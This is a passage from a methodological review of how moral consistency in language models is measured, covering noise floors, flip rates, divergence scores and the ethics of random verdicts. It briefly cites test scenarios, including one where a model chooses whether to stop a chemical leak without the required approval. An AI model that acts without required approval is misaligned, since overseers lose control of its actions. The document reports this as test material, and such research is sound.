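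Noise can't explain all of the inconsistency in this study. When each condition has one run, noise is equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, so it should barely change the overall share of authors whom a model judges to be in the wrong. For Ernie, that share fell from 54.9% to 30.9% on the Reddit dilemmas when both languages changed, while chance alone would typically move it by about 2 points. The net change was more than twice its standard error for eight of the nine models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose change was small enough to be due to chance.

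A net change in verdicts gives only a minimum for how much of the flip rate is not sampling noise. Ernie's verdict changed on 36.5% of the Reddit dilemmas, and the average shift was 24 points. That shift implies that at least 0.24², or 5.8 points, of the flip rate is not noise, but the true figure could be as high as nearly all 36.5 points.

Comparing the conditions narrows the range of possible noise for some models. A systematic shift can only add to the expected flip rate, so a model's noise can't be higher than its lowest flip rate in the study. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing only the reasoning language flipped 7.7% of verdicts for GPT-OSS 20B and 8.3% for Grok 4, while changing only the story's language flipped 13.2% and 14.9%. If the noise was similar in all four conditions, a systematic shift accounts for at least 5.5 points of the 13.2% for GPT-OSS 20B and 6.6 points of the 14.9%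 for Grok 4.

Part of the effect could still come from one translator's choice of words rather than from the language itself. When Li and colleagues replaced their translations of the Reddit dilemmas with Google's, the average drop in harsh verdicts shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

### What survives in each study

The floors in this table are in different units. For the Reddit dilemmas, the floor and the change are shares of single verdicts. For Blandfort and colleagues, both are percentage-point changes in an average. The Reddit figures use the matching floor based on three runs.

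| Study and change | Runs per case | Noise floor | Reported change | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, surface edits | 3 original, 1 edited | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 2 to 5 points on average; unclear for DeepSeek |
| The same, point of view | 3 original, 1 edited | 2.8–5.5% | 24.3% | About 19 to 22 points, partly or mostly from new instructions |
| The same, persuasion | 3 original, 1 edited | 2.8–5.5% | 10.8% | About 5 to 8 points, some of it possibly justified |
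| Blandfort and colleagues, whom to save | 8 | 1.1 points | 15.0 points | Nearly all |
| The same, BBQ | 8 | 1.7 points | 17.7 points | Nearly all |
| The same, DailyDilemmas | 8 | 2.5 points, from earlier work | 12.3 points | Most |
| Nokhiz and colleagues, reframed questions | 1 | Not measured | Up to 78%; 18% overall | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues, English to Chinese | 1 | Not measured | 20.2% | A net shift for eight of nine models on the Reddit dilemmas; the rest is unknown |

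## Which scores can be compared across models and studies?

Studies of moral consistency report flip rates, percentage-point shifts, entropies, correlations and composite indexes. Readers often can't convert one score into another, and two scores calculated from the same verdicts can rank the same models in opposite orders. Comparisons are safest with a score that doesn't depend on choices that vary between studies, most importantly the number of runs, the temperature, the number of verdicts a model can choose from, and how close the verdict probabilities in the test cases are to an even split.

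### Three models and three rankings

Suppose three invented models each have the same two probabilities of "report" on every pair of cases in a test.

| Model | Monday | Thursday | Raw flip rate | Excess flip rate | Shift in probability | Flip rate under greedy decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 48% | 0 points | 0 points | 0% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 30% | 9 points | 30 points | 0% |
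| C | 0.52 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.2 points | 4 points | 100% |

B is the most consistent model by raw flip rate, and C is the least. A is the most consistent by shift, and B is the least. A and B never change their verdicts under greedy decoding, while C changes its verdict every time.

The raw flip rate includes sampling noise, and the greedy flip rate measures only how often the most probable verdict changes. The shift and the excess flip rate measure how differently the model responds to the two days, so they are the scores to use for moral inconsistency. Both change with the temperature.

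### Flip rates

Adding runs doesn't change the expected raw flip rate when the tester compares single verdicts. Some studies compare majority verdicts instead, which makes the flip rate depend on the number of runs. Model B's flip rate falls from 30% with one run of each case to 22% with the majority of three runs and 2% with the majority of 25. Model C's stays near 50% with few runs but would reach about 90% with 1,700. With enough runs, the majority flip rate approaches the greedy flip rate.

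Sauter and Schirmer's flip rate compares the most probable actions. They also report a "boundary mass", the share of scenarios in which the probability is within a chosen distance of one half. Publishing this alongside any flip rate is useful because it shows how many verdicts a small shift could reverse.

Extra verdict options usually raise the raw flip rate. Suppose the tester splits "report" into "tell the manager" and "tell the police", and model B picks each of them equally often on both days. Its three probabilities are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on Monday, and 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 on Thursday. The flip rate rises from 30% to 65%, although the model's view of reporting is the same as before. For any number of verdicts, the excess flip rate on one pair is

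$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of verdict $k$ in the two cases. Here it falls from 9 points to 6.75. A reader who wants to compare a five-verdict test with a two-verdict test therefore has to merge the five verdicts into two first, which is possible only if the researchers published how often each verdict occurred.

Flip rates also depend on how ambiguous the cases are. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports that the average consistency score of 12 models was 84.8% on scenarios with clear moral answers and 60.7% on highly ambiguous ones. Two studies that gave the same models different mixtures of clear and ambiguous cases could reach very different conclusions about how consistent the models are.

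### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how well two sets of labels agree. If $P_o$ is the share of pairs with matching verdicts, and $P_e$ is the share that would match if the verdicts on the two days were unrelated, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated verdicts would produce. This helps when comparing tests with different numbers of options. Completely random verdicts match 50% of the time with two options and 20% of the time with five, but kappa is zero in both tests.

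However, "chance" in kappa means the agreement that would result from the overall share of each verdict, not sampling noise. Models A, B and C all have a kappa of zero, even though A has no shift and B has a large one. Each model's probabilities are the same on every pair, so its verdict on one day gives no information about its verdict on the other.

The mix of cases can also change kappa without changing the flip rate. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with no shift, where the model is evenly split on ten and 99% certain on the rest, the expected flip rate is 6.8%. If the model prefers "report" in all 90 clear pairs, kappa is about 0.39. If it prefers "do not report" in half of them, kappa is about 0.86. A tester who uses kappa should also calculate it between re-runs of the same cases and interpret the difference between the two values.

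Yang and colleagues use a related score, the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is negative when an edit tends to reverse verdicts. It equals kappa when the overall share of "report" is the same on both days, so it depends on the mixture of cases in the same way kappa does.

### Entropy and divergence

Entropy doesn't show which verdict a model favors, and its maximum grows with the number of options, from 1 bit for two verdicts to 2.3 bits for five. Dividing by the maximum puts every test on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model split evenly between two verdicts still scores 1 on a two-verdict test and 0.43 on a five-verdict test. Estimates from few runs are also too low on average. For a model split evenly between two verdicts, ten runs give an average of 0.92 bits instead of 1.

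Divergence scores compare the verdict probabilities of two cases directly. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each set with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

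Yang and colleagues favor these divergence scores partly because a greedy flip rate misses changes that leave the most probable verdict the same, such as a fall in its probability from 0.95 to 0.85. They also found that divergence scores detect effects far more often than flip rates do. Another advantage is that splitting a verdict into two labels doesn't change either score, provided the model divides its answers between the new labels in the same proportions in both cases. Neither score shows which verdict became more likely.

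JSD is safer to compare than KL because it always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0, 0.169 and 0.001 for models A, B and C, which ranks them in the same order as the shift in probability. KL has no upper limit and depends on which case comes first. For model B, it is 0.51 bits from Monday to Thursday but infinite from Thursday to Monday, because "do not report" has a probability of zero on Monday.

Researchers usually avoid infinite KL values by adding a small number to every count, but the result then depends on that number. Suppose model B gives 20 "report" verdicts in 20 Monday runs and 14 in 20 Thursday runs. Adding half a verdict to each count gives a KL of 0.8 bits from Thursday to Monday, while adding a hundredth of a verdict gives 2.4 bits. The result also depends on the base of the logarithm, and a KL in bits is 1.44 times the value calculated with natural logarithms.

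Sampling noise inflates both divergences. If a model is evenly split on both days and the tester runs each case ten times, the average JSD is about 0.04 bits. A true shift in the probability of a verdict from 0.62 to 0.38 would produce the same value. Reading token probabilities avoids this, but a tester who has to count verdicts needs to subtract the JSD that re-runs produce.

Two consistency scores can rank the same models in opposite order, as a pilot study shows. Liang proposed Moral Consistency Variance, the average KL divergence between a model's verdict probabilities on a plain prompt and on five altered prompts that kept the text of the dilemma and the two options unchanged. On 50 synthetic dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a score of 0.023 and a flip rate of 1.2%. SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small open model, had a score of 0.006 and a flip rate of 29.2%. Gemini was therefore about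 four times less consistent than SmolLM2 by Moral Consistency Variance, but about 24 times more consistent by flip rate.

This is probably because Gemini was nearly certain of most verdicts and SmolLM2 was close to evenly split. A change in probability from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the most probable verdict but has a KL of only 0.005 bits, compared with 0.036 bits for a change from 0.99 to 0.95, which reverses nothing. Liang presents the score as a way to find changes that flip rates miss. It does find them, but ranking models by this score alone would be misleading.

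Scores for free text have even more parts that can vary between studies. In SaGE, an early example, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model write the moral rule behind each of five answers to paraphrased questions. They converted the rules into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measured how similar the rules were, and combined the similarities into an entropy score. The formula as printed doesn't give five identical rules the top score of 1, so the published scores must come from a slightly different calculation. The highest score among 11 models was 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above GPT-4. Without the score for five answers to the *same* question, a reader can't tell how far sampling noise alone would pull a model's score below 1. Changing the rule-writing model or the similarity measure could also change every score.

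### Differences in probability and log-odds

The signed difference in probability, $p - q$, has the fewest problems. Its estimate is unbiased for any number of runs, and splitting "do not report" into several verdicts leaves it unchanged. It also has a practical meaning, since a shift of 30 points means that 30 more people in every 100 would be told to report. Sauter and Schirmer point out that its average over scenarios equals the average marginal component effect, which survey researchers already use.

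The tester has to keep the sign of each difference, though. If a model is evenly split on both days and each case gets ten runs, sampling noise alone produces differences that average 18 points when their signs are ignored. The direction of the edit also matters. In two of the tests by Blandfort and colleagues, models responded unequally to opposite cues in about 40% of the conditions where they had shown no preference. A study using only one cue would have missed this.

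A difference in probability still depends on how close the cases are. A model that already answers "report" 99% of the time can't become more than one point more likely to do so, however strongly an edit pushes it in that direction. The difference in log-odds has no such ceiling:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

It also has a known relation to temperature for one-token verdicts, so a reader can convert it from one temperature to another. But a few runs can't measure it when a probability is near 0 or 1, and for model B the difference is infinite.

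Huang offers the most useful analysis of closeness, based on the study of yes-no bias in 20 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has two possible courses of action. Models first rated how acceptable each one was, using several scales and wordings, and the difference between the average ratings gave a leaning $\theta$ from −1 to 1. Huang then modeled the probability of endorsing the first course under two opposite ways of asking:

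$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

The susceptibility $m$ is how far the way of asking moves the model along the rating scale. The width $s$ is how gradually the verdict changes as the leaning changes. A model with a small $s$ switches abruptly from one verdict to the other near $\theta = 0$, and a model with a large $s$ often gives mixed verdicts.

The table shows three invented models with the same susceptibility, $m = 0.1$. The largest and smallest widths are the extremes across Huang's 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

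| Width $s$ | Shift on an evenly balanced dilemma | Shift on a dilemma with $\theta = 0.5$ | Difference in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 5 points | 5 points | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 17 points | 9 points | 0.7 |
| 0.03 | 93 points | 0 points | 6.7 |

The third model would look perfectly consistent in a test of clear dilemmas and extremely inconsistent in a test of balanced ones. The difference in log-odds, $2m/s$, is the same for both kinds of dilemma, so it is the better score for comparing tests of different difficulty. However, it depends on $s$ as well as on the model's susceptibility.

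A small average shift can therefore have several explanations, and Huang found three among models with averages near zero. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still barely reacted to how it was asked, so it was probably robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and it appears to have had two sizable biases in opposite directions, one toward the word "no" and one toward the option printed first. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched so abruptly between verdicts that the test could not measure its susceptibility well.

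The statistical model makes the simplifying assumption that the two ways of asking shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and its estimates depend mostly on the few dilemmas near an even split. Each language model also supplies its own ratings, so the same value of $m$ may mean different things for two models. The width is not the sampling temperature, since Huang ran everything at temperature 1.

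The table shows how each of the four choices affects each score. The last column assumes that the difference in log-odds between the two cases stays the same.

| Score | More runs | Different temperature | More verdict options | Closer cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw flip rate, single verdicts | Same on average | Changes | Usually higher | Higher |
| Excess flip rate, unbiased estimate | Same on average | Changes | Changes | Higher |
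| Kappa | Nearly the same | Changes | Partly corrected | Usually lower |
| Entropy | Rises to the true value | Changes | Higher maximum | Higher |
| JSD and KL | Fall to the true value | Change | Same if new labels only divide old ones evenly across cases | Higher |
| Difference in probability | Same on average | Changes | Same for an unchanged verdict | Larger |
| Difference in log-odds | Unstable with few runs | Convertible for one-token verdicts | Same if new options draw equally from both verdicts | Same |

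No score in the table has the same value in every study. The average difference in probability is the best main score for comparing models on one set of cases at the settings people use, together with the excess flip rate to catch shifts that cancel out. The difference in log-odds is better for comparing tests of different closeness, where the tester can measure it. The robustness score from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire study is a poor choice for either purpose because it depends heavily on temperature.

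### The largest rate minus the smallest

Some studies test several versions of a case and report the gap between the highest and lowest rates. A 2026 audit of how models handle negation did this with 16 models and 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has a chance to rob a store. Models had to agree or disagree with one of four sentences: that he should rob the store, that he should not, that he should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store, or that he should not save her if it means robbing the store. The researchers ran each version 30 times at a temperature of 0.7.

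The researchers counted a model as endorsing the robbery when it agreed with the first or third sentence, or disagreed with the second or fourth. The index is the highest endorsement rate among the four versions minus the lowest. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two small open models.

An index like this is positive even when the versions make no difference. With $n$ runs of each of four versions and the same true rate $p$, its expected value is about

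$$2.06\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

because the largest and smallest of four draws from a normal distribution are 2.06 standard deviations apart on average. For $p = 0.5$ and 30 runs, that is 0.19. It would be 0.10 with two versions and 0.28 with ten, so a study that tries more wordings will report a larger index for the same model.

The 0.19 applies to one model on one dilemma. The audit's scores for whole models seem to come from endorsement rates averaged over all 14 dilemmas, which gives 420 runs per version and lowers the noise to at most about 0.05. The researchers estimated the noise by simulation and subtracted it. The correction was between 0.02 and 0.05 for 15 of the 16 models. It was larger for Gemini 3 Flash, whose index fell from 0.18 to 0.07, moving it from second lowest to lowest. Every model's index exceeded the noise in all 2,000 simulations, so noise doesn't explain the main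 result.

A drawback of averaging over dilemmas first is that opposite changes cancel. The audit also gives scores for seven subject areas with two dilemmas each. These scores average 0.50, compared with 0.45 for whole models, as expected with less cancellation and more noise.

The researchers also ran seven models at temperature zero. An earlier version of their index rose by 0.13, and they concluded that sampling had been hiding the instability. But lowering the temperature could by itself cause an increase this large, because greedy decoding exaggerates small differences between rates on either side of one half. The check is good evidence that framing has an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is larger than it seemed.

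A bigger problem is that the program counted some replies as endorsements when they were not. Two people coded 198 of the replies, including the short explanations the models wrote after their decisions. Of the 102 replies that the program had counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not genuine. In 25 of those, the model opposed the action in its explanation. Disagreeing with "He should not rob the store" counts as endorsing robbery, but a model that overlooks "not" may disagree because it opposes robbery. A model that disagreed with every sentence would get the highest possible index, 1.

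This affects comparisons between models because the errors were not spread evenly. The program's labels agreed well with the human ones for Chinese commercial models (kappa 0.90) and fairly well for American ones (0.74), but poorly for the small open models (0.25). By the program's count, endorsement under the two negated versions ranged from 21% to 100% across the three groups. By the human count, all three groups were between 32% and 36%. Much of the small open models' apparent endorsement of robbery therefore came from the scoring. These models did have a serious fault, however, because their decisions contradicted their explanations in 32% of the coded replies, compared with 3% to 5% for the other groups.

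### A score with the noise removed

Libert and colleagues designed a score that subtracts sampling noise. They tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model chooses whether to stop a chemical leak without the required approval. In another, it chooses whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, whether to tell a customer about a data policy or link to it. Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and the researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times at a temperature of 0.7.

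Let $\hat p_{jk}$ be the share of runs in which the model acts at level $j$ in paraphrase $k$, and let $\bar p_j$ be the average over the five paraphrases. The observed variance between paraphrases is

$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat p_{jk} - \bar p_j)^2$$

If the paraphrases made no difference, sampling alone would produce a variance of $\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)/100$. Libert and colleagues subtract this and replace any negative result with zero. They then average over the five levels and convert the result into a stability score:

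$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{\max\left(0,\; s_j^2 - \bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)/100\right)}{0.30}}$$

The 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have, reached when two are 0 and three are 1, or the reverse. A score of 1 means that wording has no measurable effect.

The subtraction removes much of the noise, but replacing negative values with zero leaves some behind. A perfect measure would give a score of 1 to a model that acts half the time whatever the wording. The correction raises this model's score from about 0.91 to about 0.96 with 100 runs, and from about 0.80 to about 0.90 with 20. Averaging over the levels before replacing negative values would reduce the remaining error.

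The decisiveness score measures how far the rates are from an even split:

$$D = 1 - \frac{4}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \bar p_j(1 - \bar p_j)$$

For a single prompt, the decisiveness score $D$ equals the earlier confidence score, $(2p-1)^2$, and would measure sampling noise well. But Libert and colleagues average $p$ over paraphrases before computing it. Suppose a model always acts in two of the five paraphrases and never in the other three. Its verdict on each prompt is predictable, yet $\bar p_j$ is 0.4 and $D$ is only 0.04. A low decisiveness score can therefore come from sensitivity to wording as well as from randomness. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 in the data-policy scenario. Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt produced opposite verdicts about half the time, which doesn't follow from the score alone.

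They also report each model's largest gap between paraphrases at any one level of stakes. These gaps ranged from 46 points for Mistral Large to 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight of the nine models had a gap above 50. This is another largest-minus-smallest score, and each model's figure is the largest of 15 gaps (five levels in three scenarios). For a model with a true rate of 0.5 everywhere, noise alone would produce a largest gap of about 20 points. Noise therefore explains little of the larger gaps, but the exact figures somewhat overestimate the effect of wording.

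Libert and colleagues tested nine models on only three scenarios, which is too few to rank them. Their overall score combines stability, decisiveness, whether the verdict moves steadily in one direction as the stakes rise, and whether the model takes an option that everyone involved prefers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical spill scenario and 0.21 on the data policy scenario. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between those two scenarios is about −0.6, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A different choice of scenarios could easily have reversed the ranking, so Libert and colleagues present their overall scores as a demonstration of the method.

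### What a study should report

Other researchers can calculate most of these scores themselves if they have the verdicts. For a study to be comparable with others, it should report:

- The number of times each verdict occurred for every prompt, with refusals and hedges counted separately.
- The exact prompts, model versions, services and dates, along with the temperature and reasoning settings.
- The number of runs of each case, and whether a flip means a difference between single verdicts, majority verdicts or most probable verdicts.
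- The re-run disagreement for both cases of each pair, measured in the same way as the flips.
- The flip rate for paraphrases that change as much text as the intended edit.
- The average signed shift and the excess flip rate, with confidence intervals and the number of independent stories behind them.
- How many cases are near an even split for each model.
- How often the program or person reading the replies gets the verdict wrong, separately for each case and each model.

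## Is a random verdict itself a moral inconsistency?

Subtracting sampling noise from a flip rate assumes that the noise isn't part of the inconsistency. Suppose a model answers "report" 60% of the time in Maria's case, whether the theft happened on Monday or Thursday. Its excess flip rate is zero, so by that measure it treats the two days alike. Yet two people who send it the same story get opposite advice 48% of the time, which looks like a failure to treat like cases alike.

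### One user or ten thousand

On one view, noise is measurement error. The model leans toward "report", a single reply measures that leaning imprecisely, and more replies would remove the error. A service could do this by running each question many times and sending the user the majority verdict. If each run has a 0.6 probability of returning "report", the majority verdict would be "report" 85% of the time with 25 runs and 98% with 101.

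The opposite view focuses on the people who receive the advice, who normally get one run, not an average. If 10,000 people bring Maria's problem to the model, it advises about 6,000 to report their colleague and 4,000 not to. Some of the colleagues may lose their jobs while others keep them, and nothing about the thefts explains the difference.

The number of users matters because fairness involves a comparison. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, in the philosopher John Broome's theory, whether one person is treated fairly depends on how others fare. If Maria is the only person who ever asks, no one else can get different advice. She can still complain that the advice is unreliable, since she might well get the opposite verdict if she asked again.

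A tester who wants to know whether the weekday affects a model's verdict is right to treat sampling noise as error, but that noise may still harm users.

### When the reasons leave the choice open

Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, argues that the principle of treating like cases alike matters in court decisions only when reasons don't settle the case. When reasons do settle it, courts that follow them will reach the same decision anyway, and a court that decides otherwise has made a mistake. Reasons can leave a case open because the choice is partly arbitrary, because nobody can rank the competing values, or because a moral concept such as honesty is vague. Marmor argues that different decisions in such cases aren't incoherent, because coherence requires only that courts apply reasons consistently.

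If morality requires Maria to report the theft, the model's fault is that it gave wrong advice to the 4,000 people it told not to. If there is no moral ranking between loyalty to a colleague and honesty toward an employer, either verdict is acceptable, and giving a mixture of the two isn't incoherent.

Someone who gets the worse outcome may still object. Marmor imagines an armed robbery for which any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate. One robber gets 10 years, and another gets 12 for a crime that is the same in every relevant way. The second robber can't call 12 years excessive in itself, but can ask why the first got less. Marmor considers two reasons to want uniform decisions. They help to dispel suspicions of prejudice, though he thinks public justifications and appeals usually do that better. They also make the law predictable, which matters for taxes but much less for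 punishments. For moral advice, suspicion of prejudice is probably the more important reason, because a user with one reply can't tell whether the verdict came from chance or from the colleague's name.

The defense also fails if the replies are too confident. If one reply is that Maria clearly must report and another is that she clearly must not, both present the matter as settled, and at most one can be right.

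Adding facts that settle a dilemma can show whether a model gives mixed verdicts only on open questions. Libert and colleagues did this in their data-policy scenario, where a model must either answer a customer's question or link to the policy. They added that everyone involved preferred the same option and that the model was permitted to choose it. GPT-5.4 gave mixed verdicts on the original dilemma but chose the preferred option in nearly all of 1,000 runs with the added facts. Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 also gave mixed verdicts on the original, but they performed poorly even with the added facts. Marmor's argument might therefore excuse GPT-5.4's mixed verdicts, but it can't excuse those of the other three models.

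But his argument about coherence applies as much to other arbitrary influences, such as the day of the week, as it does to chance. If either verdict is acceptable, it isn't obviously incoherent to recommend reporting every Monday thief and no Thursday thief. Unlike that rule, a random draw can give both thieves the same chance of being reported.

### Can the draw be a fair lottery?

Broome thinks that fairness sometimes requires a lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) explains his theory. A person has a claim to something when fairness is the reason they are owed it. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives each a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to getting the kidney. If one claim is slightly stronger, that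 patient should have a better chance, but the other should still have some. For example, a lottery in proportion to strength would give claims of 0.6 and 0.4 chances of 60% and 40%.

This defense works better for a model that has to choose between two patients than for one that advises Maria. Advice isn't scarce, so the model could give all 10,000 users the same verdict. The shop owner and the colleague may have competing claims, but Maria asked what she should do, and she didn't agree to settle it by a random draw.

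A lottery also has to give equal claims equal chances. *The Equality of Lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends lotteries for school places partly because they exclude unjust influences. Random sampling from a model excludes such influences only if they don't affect the verdict probability. If a model recommends reporting 60% of thieves who steal on a Monday and 40% of those who steal on a Thursday, the lottery is unfair. Someone who accepts the lottery defense can therefore still use the excess flip rate to measure whether the chances are equal.

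Courts allow some kinds of luck and forbid others. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, points out that a judge who decided a case by coin toss would commit very serious misconduct, yet most courts assign cases to judges by lottery. Judges may disagree about the same case, and Waldron, in *Lucky in Your Judge*, regards the luck of which judge one gets as a real moral problem that no legal system can eliminate. Which run a model's user gets is also a matter of luck. A company can remove much of that luck by paying for more runs, but it would be expensive for a court to have 25 judges hear every case.

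Jain and colleagues also argue for randomness because fixed decisions can repeat the same mistake. Suppose ten employers can each interview 30% of a group of equally qualified applicants. If all ten use the same fixed ranking, 70% of the applicants get no interviews. If each employer draws lots separately, only 2.8% get none.

The benefit is less clear for Maria's question, where a repeated mistake would affect many people once each. Suppose there is a 60% chance that "report" is the right advice. Over 10,000 answers, a system that always recommends reporting will be wrong either every time or never, with an average of 4,000 wrong answers. A system that recommends it 60% of the time will give either about 4,000 wrong answers or about 6,000, with an average of 4,800. Randomness avoids the risk that everyone gets wrong advice, but it produces more wrong advice on average.

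### Moral uncertainty and refusals

An even split could also reflect real moral uncertainty. Testers often choose hard dilemmas, so they should expect some even splits. Court rulings can split evenly for a similar reason. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a mathematical model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which only the most evenly balanced cases go to trial, so the rulings of a healthy legal system can look random.

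Drawing a verdict at random is a poor way to express uncertainty, because the user sees only "report" or "do not report". The probability of each verdict also changes with the sampling temperature, so it isn't a clean measure of uncertainty. When a case is close, the model could instead say so to every user and explain why, which would treat users alike and give them more information than a random verdict.

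Libert and colleagues' decisiveness score does not penalize this solution, since it rates consistent deferral as highly as consistent action. But when the model defers, Maria still has to decide, and in their chemical-spill scenario the leak continues while the model waits for approval. A model can also defer inconsistently, for example by deferring more often for Thursday thefts than for Monday ones.

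### Is there a policy behind the verdicts?

Treating noise as measurement error assumes that the model has a stable view to measure. Libert and colleagues offer two hypotheses and think their data fit both. The first is that the model has a hidden policy, but researchers observe it with error that depends on the wording. In that case, competing training objectives or weak moral reasoning could make the verdicts incoherent. The second is that there is no hidden policy and the unstable verdicts are themselves the policy, because a model predicts the next token from the text it receives, so the wording helps determine the verdict.

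The remedy depends on which of the two hypotheses is true. If a policy exists, developers could train the model to ignore wording and to defer consistently when it would otherwise guess. Libert and colleagues argue that without a policy, training a model on its outputs can't be enough, and developers would have to rely on guardrails and limit where they use the model.

A stable average doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because a loaded die also has a stable average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, show what averaging can do. They split a model's errors into a systematic part, the bias, and a random part, the variance:

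$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

In one experiment, researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging can therefore make a model more predictable even if the model has no policy.

Their main score, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It requires a right answer. With squared error, a model that answers "report" 60% of the time would score as follows:

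| Right verdict | Squared bias | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Do not report | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |

Nobody can calculate the bias or the share without agreement on the right verdict. The variance is 0.24 either way, but this is just half the re-run disagreement. For an open moral question, this method therefore adds little to re-running the prompt.

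Hägele and colleagues give a reason to expect more randomness when models reason at length. For each science question, they divided a model's answers into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning had similar accuracy, but more of their error was random. This variance includes more than sampling noise, because the researchers also changed the example questions in the prompt. On open-ended safety questions, the meaning of the replies also varied more where models reasoned longer. The study used 2025 models and didn't test moral dilemmas like Maria's.

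A tester could also help decide between Libert and colleagues' hypotheses by showing a model two of its own conflicting replies to Maria's case, in both orders, and asking which verdict it endorses. If the model has a hidden policy, it should usually choose the same verdict in both orders. If it mostly chooses whichever reply comes first, or whichever comes last, that would count against a policy.

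Another test is to train a model to give the same verdict to paraphrases of some stories, then check whether its verdicts also become steadier on unrelated stories. If they become steadier only on the trained stories, that would suggest the model had learned particular answers. Libert and colleagues also propose studying the models' internal workings. The strongest evidence for a policy would be an internal signal that predicts the verdict in every wording and that researchers can alter to change the verdict.

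The answer may differ between topics. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the customer's question directly in nearly every run, at every level of stakes. It still did so after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. That looks like a firm rule, though not a sensible one. In another scenario, however, the same model's verdicts changed a great deal with the wording.

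### People change their answers too

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions included facts such as the patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they would gain. Volunteers answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions came up in every session. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard ones. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six.

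These figures understate how often two answers differ. If $m$ is the average share of answers that match a person's usual choice and $s$ is its standard deviation across people, the re-run disagreement is about

$$2(m - m^2 - s^2)$$

For one hard question, $m$ was 0.858 and $s$ was 0.141, which gives 20%. The other two hard questions give 19% and 17%, while the easy questions give 1% to 2%.

People changed their answers more often when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because the unusual answers to the hard questions took longer on average. Some people may have been indifferent, in which case choosing different patients on different days would fit a stable view, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves would care who was chosen.

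The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict choices between other patients. Predictions from two sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time. For an invented person who always followed one fixed rule, the predictions agreed only 89% of the time, so more than half of the 20% disagreement came from the method rather than from people changing how they decide.

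In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. People answered twice, 6 to 8 days apart, and 241 of them answered a third time about a week later. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not".

| Change | First to second round | Second to third round |
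| --- | --- | --- |
| Any change in rating | 49% | 43% |
| Moved from one side of the scale to the other | 14% | 12% |
| Moved to or from "neither" | 11% | 9% |

The 14% is an average over dilemmas with rates from 8% to 20%. If "neither" counts as a verdict, about 25% of verdicts changed the first time and 21% the second.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether these changes are measurement error or real instability, but they found little evidence that people had changed their minds for a reason. A considered change should last, but people who had switched sides before had about five times the odds of switching between the second and third rounds. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it.

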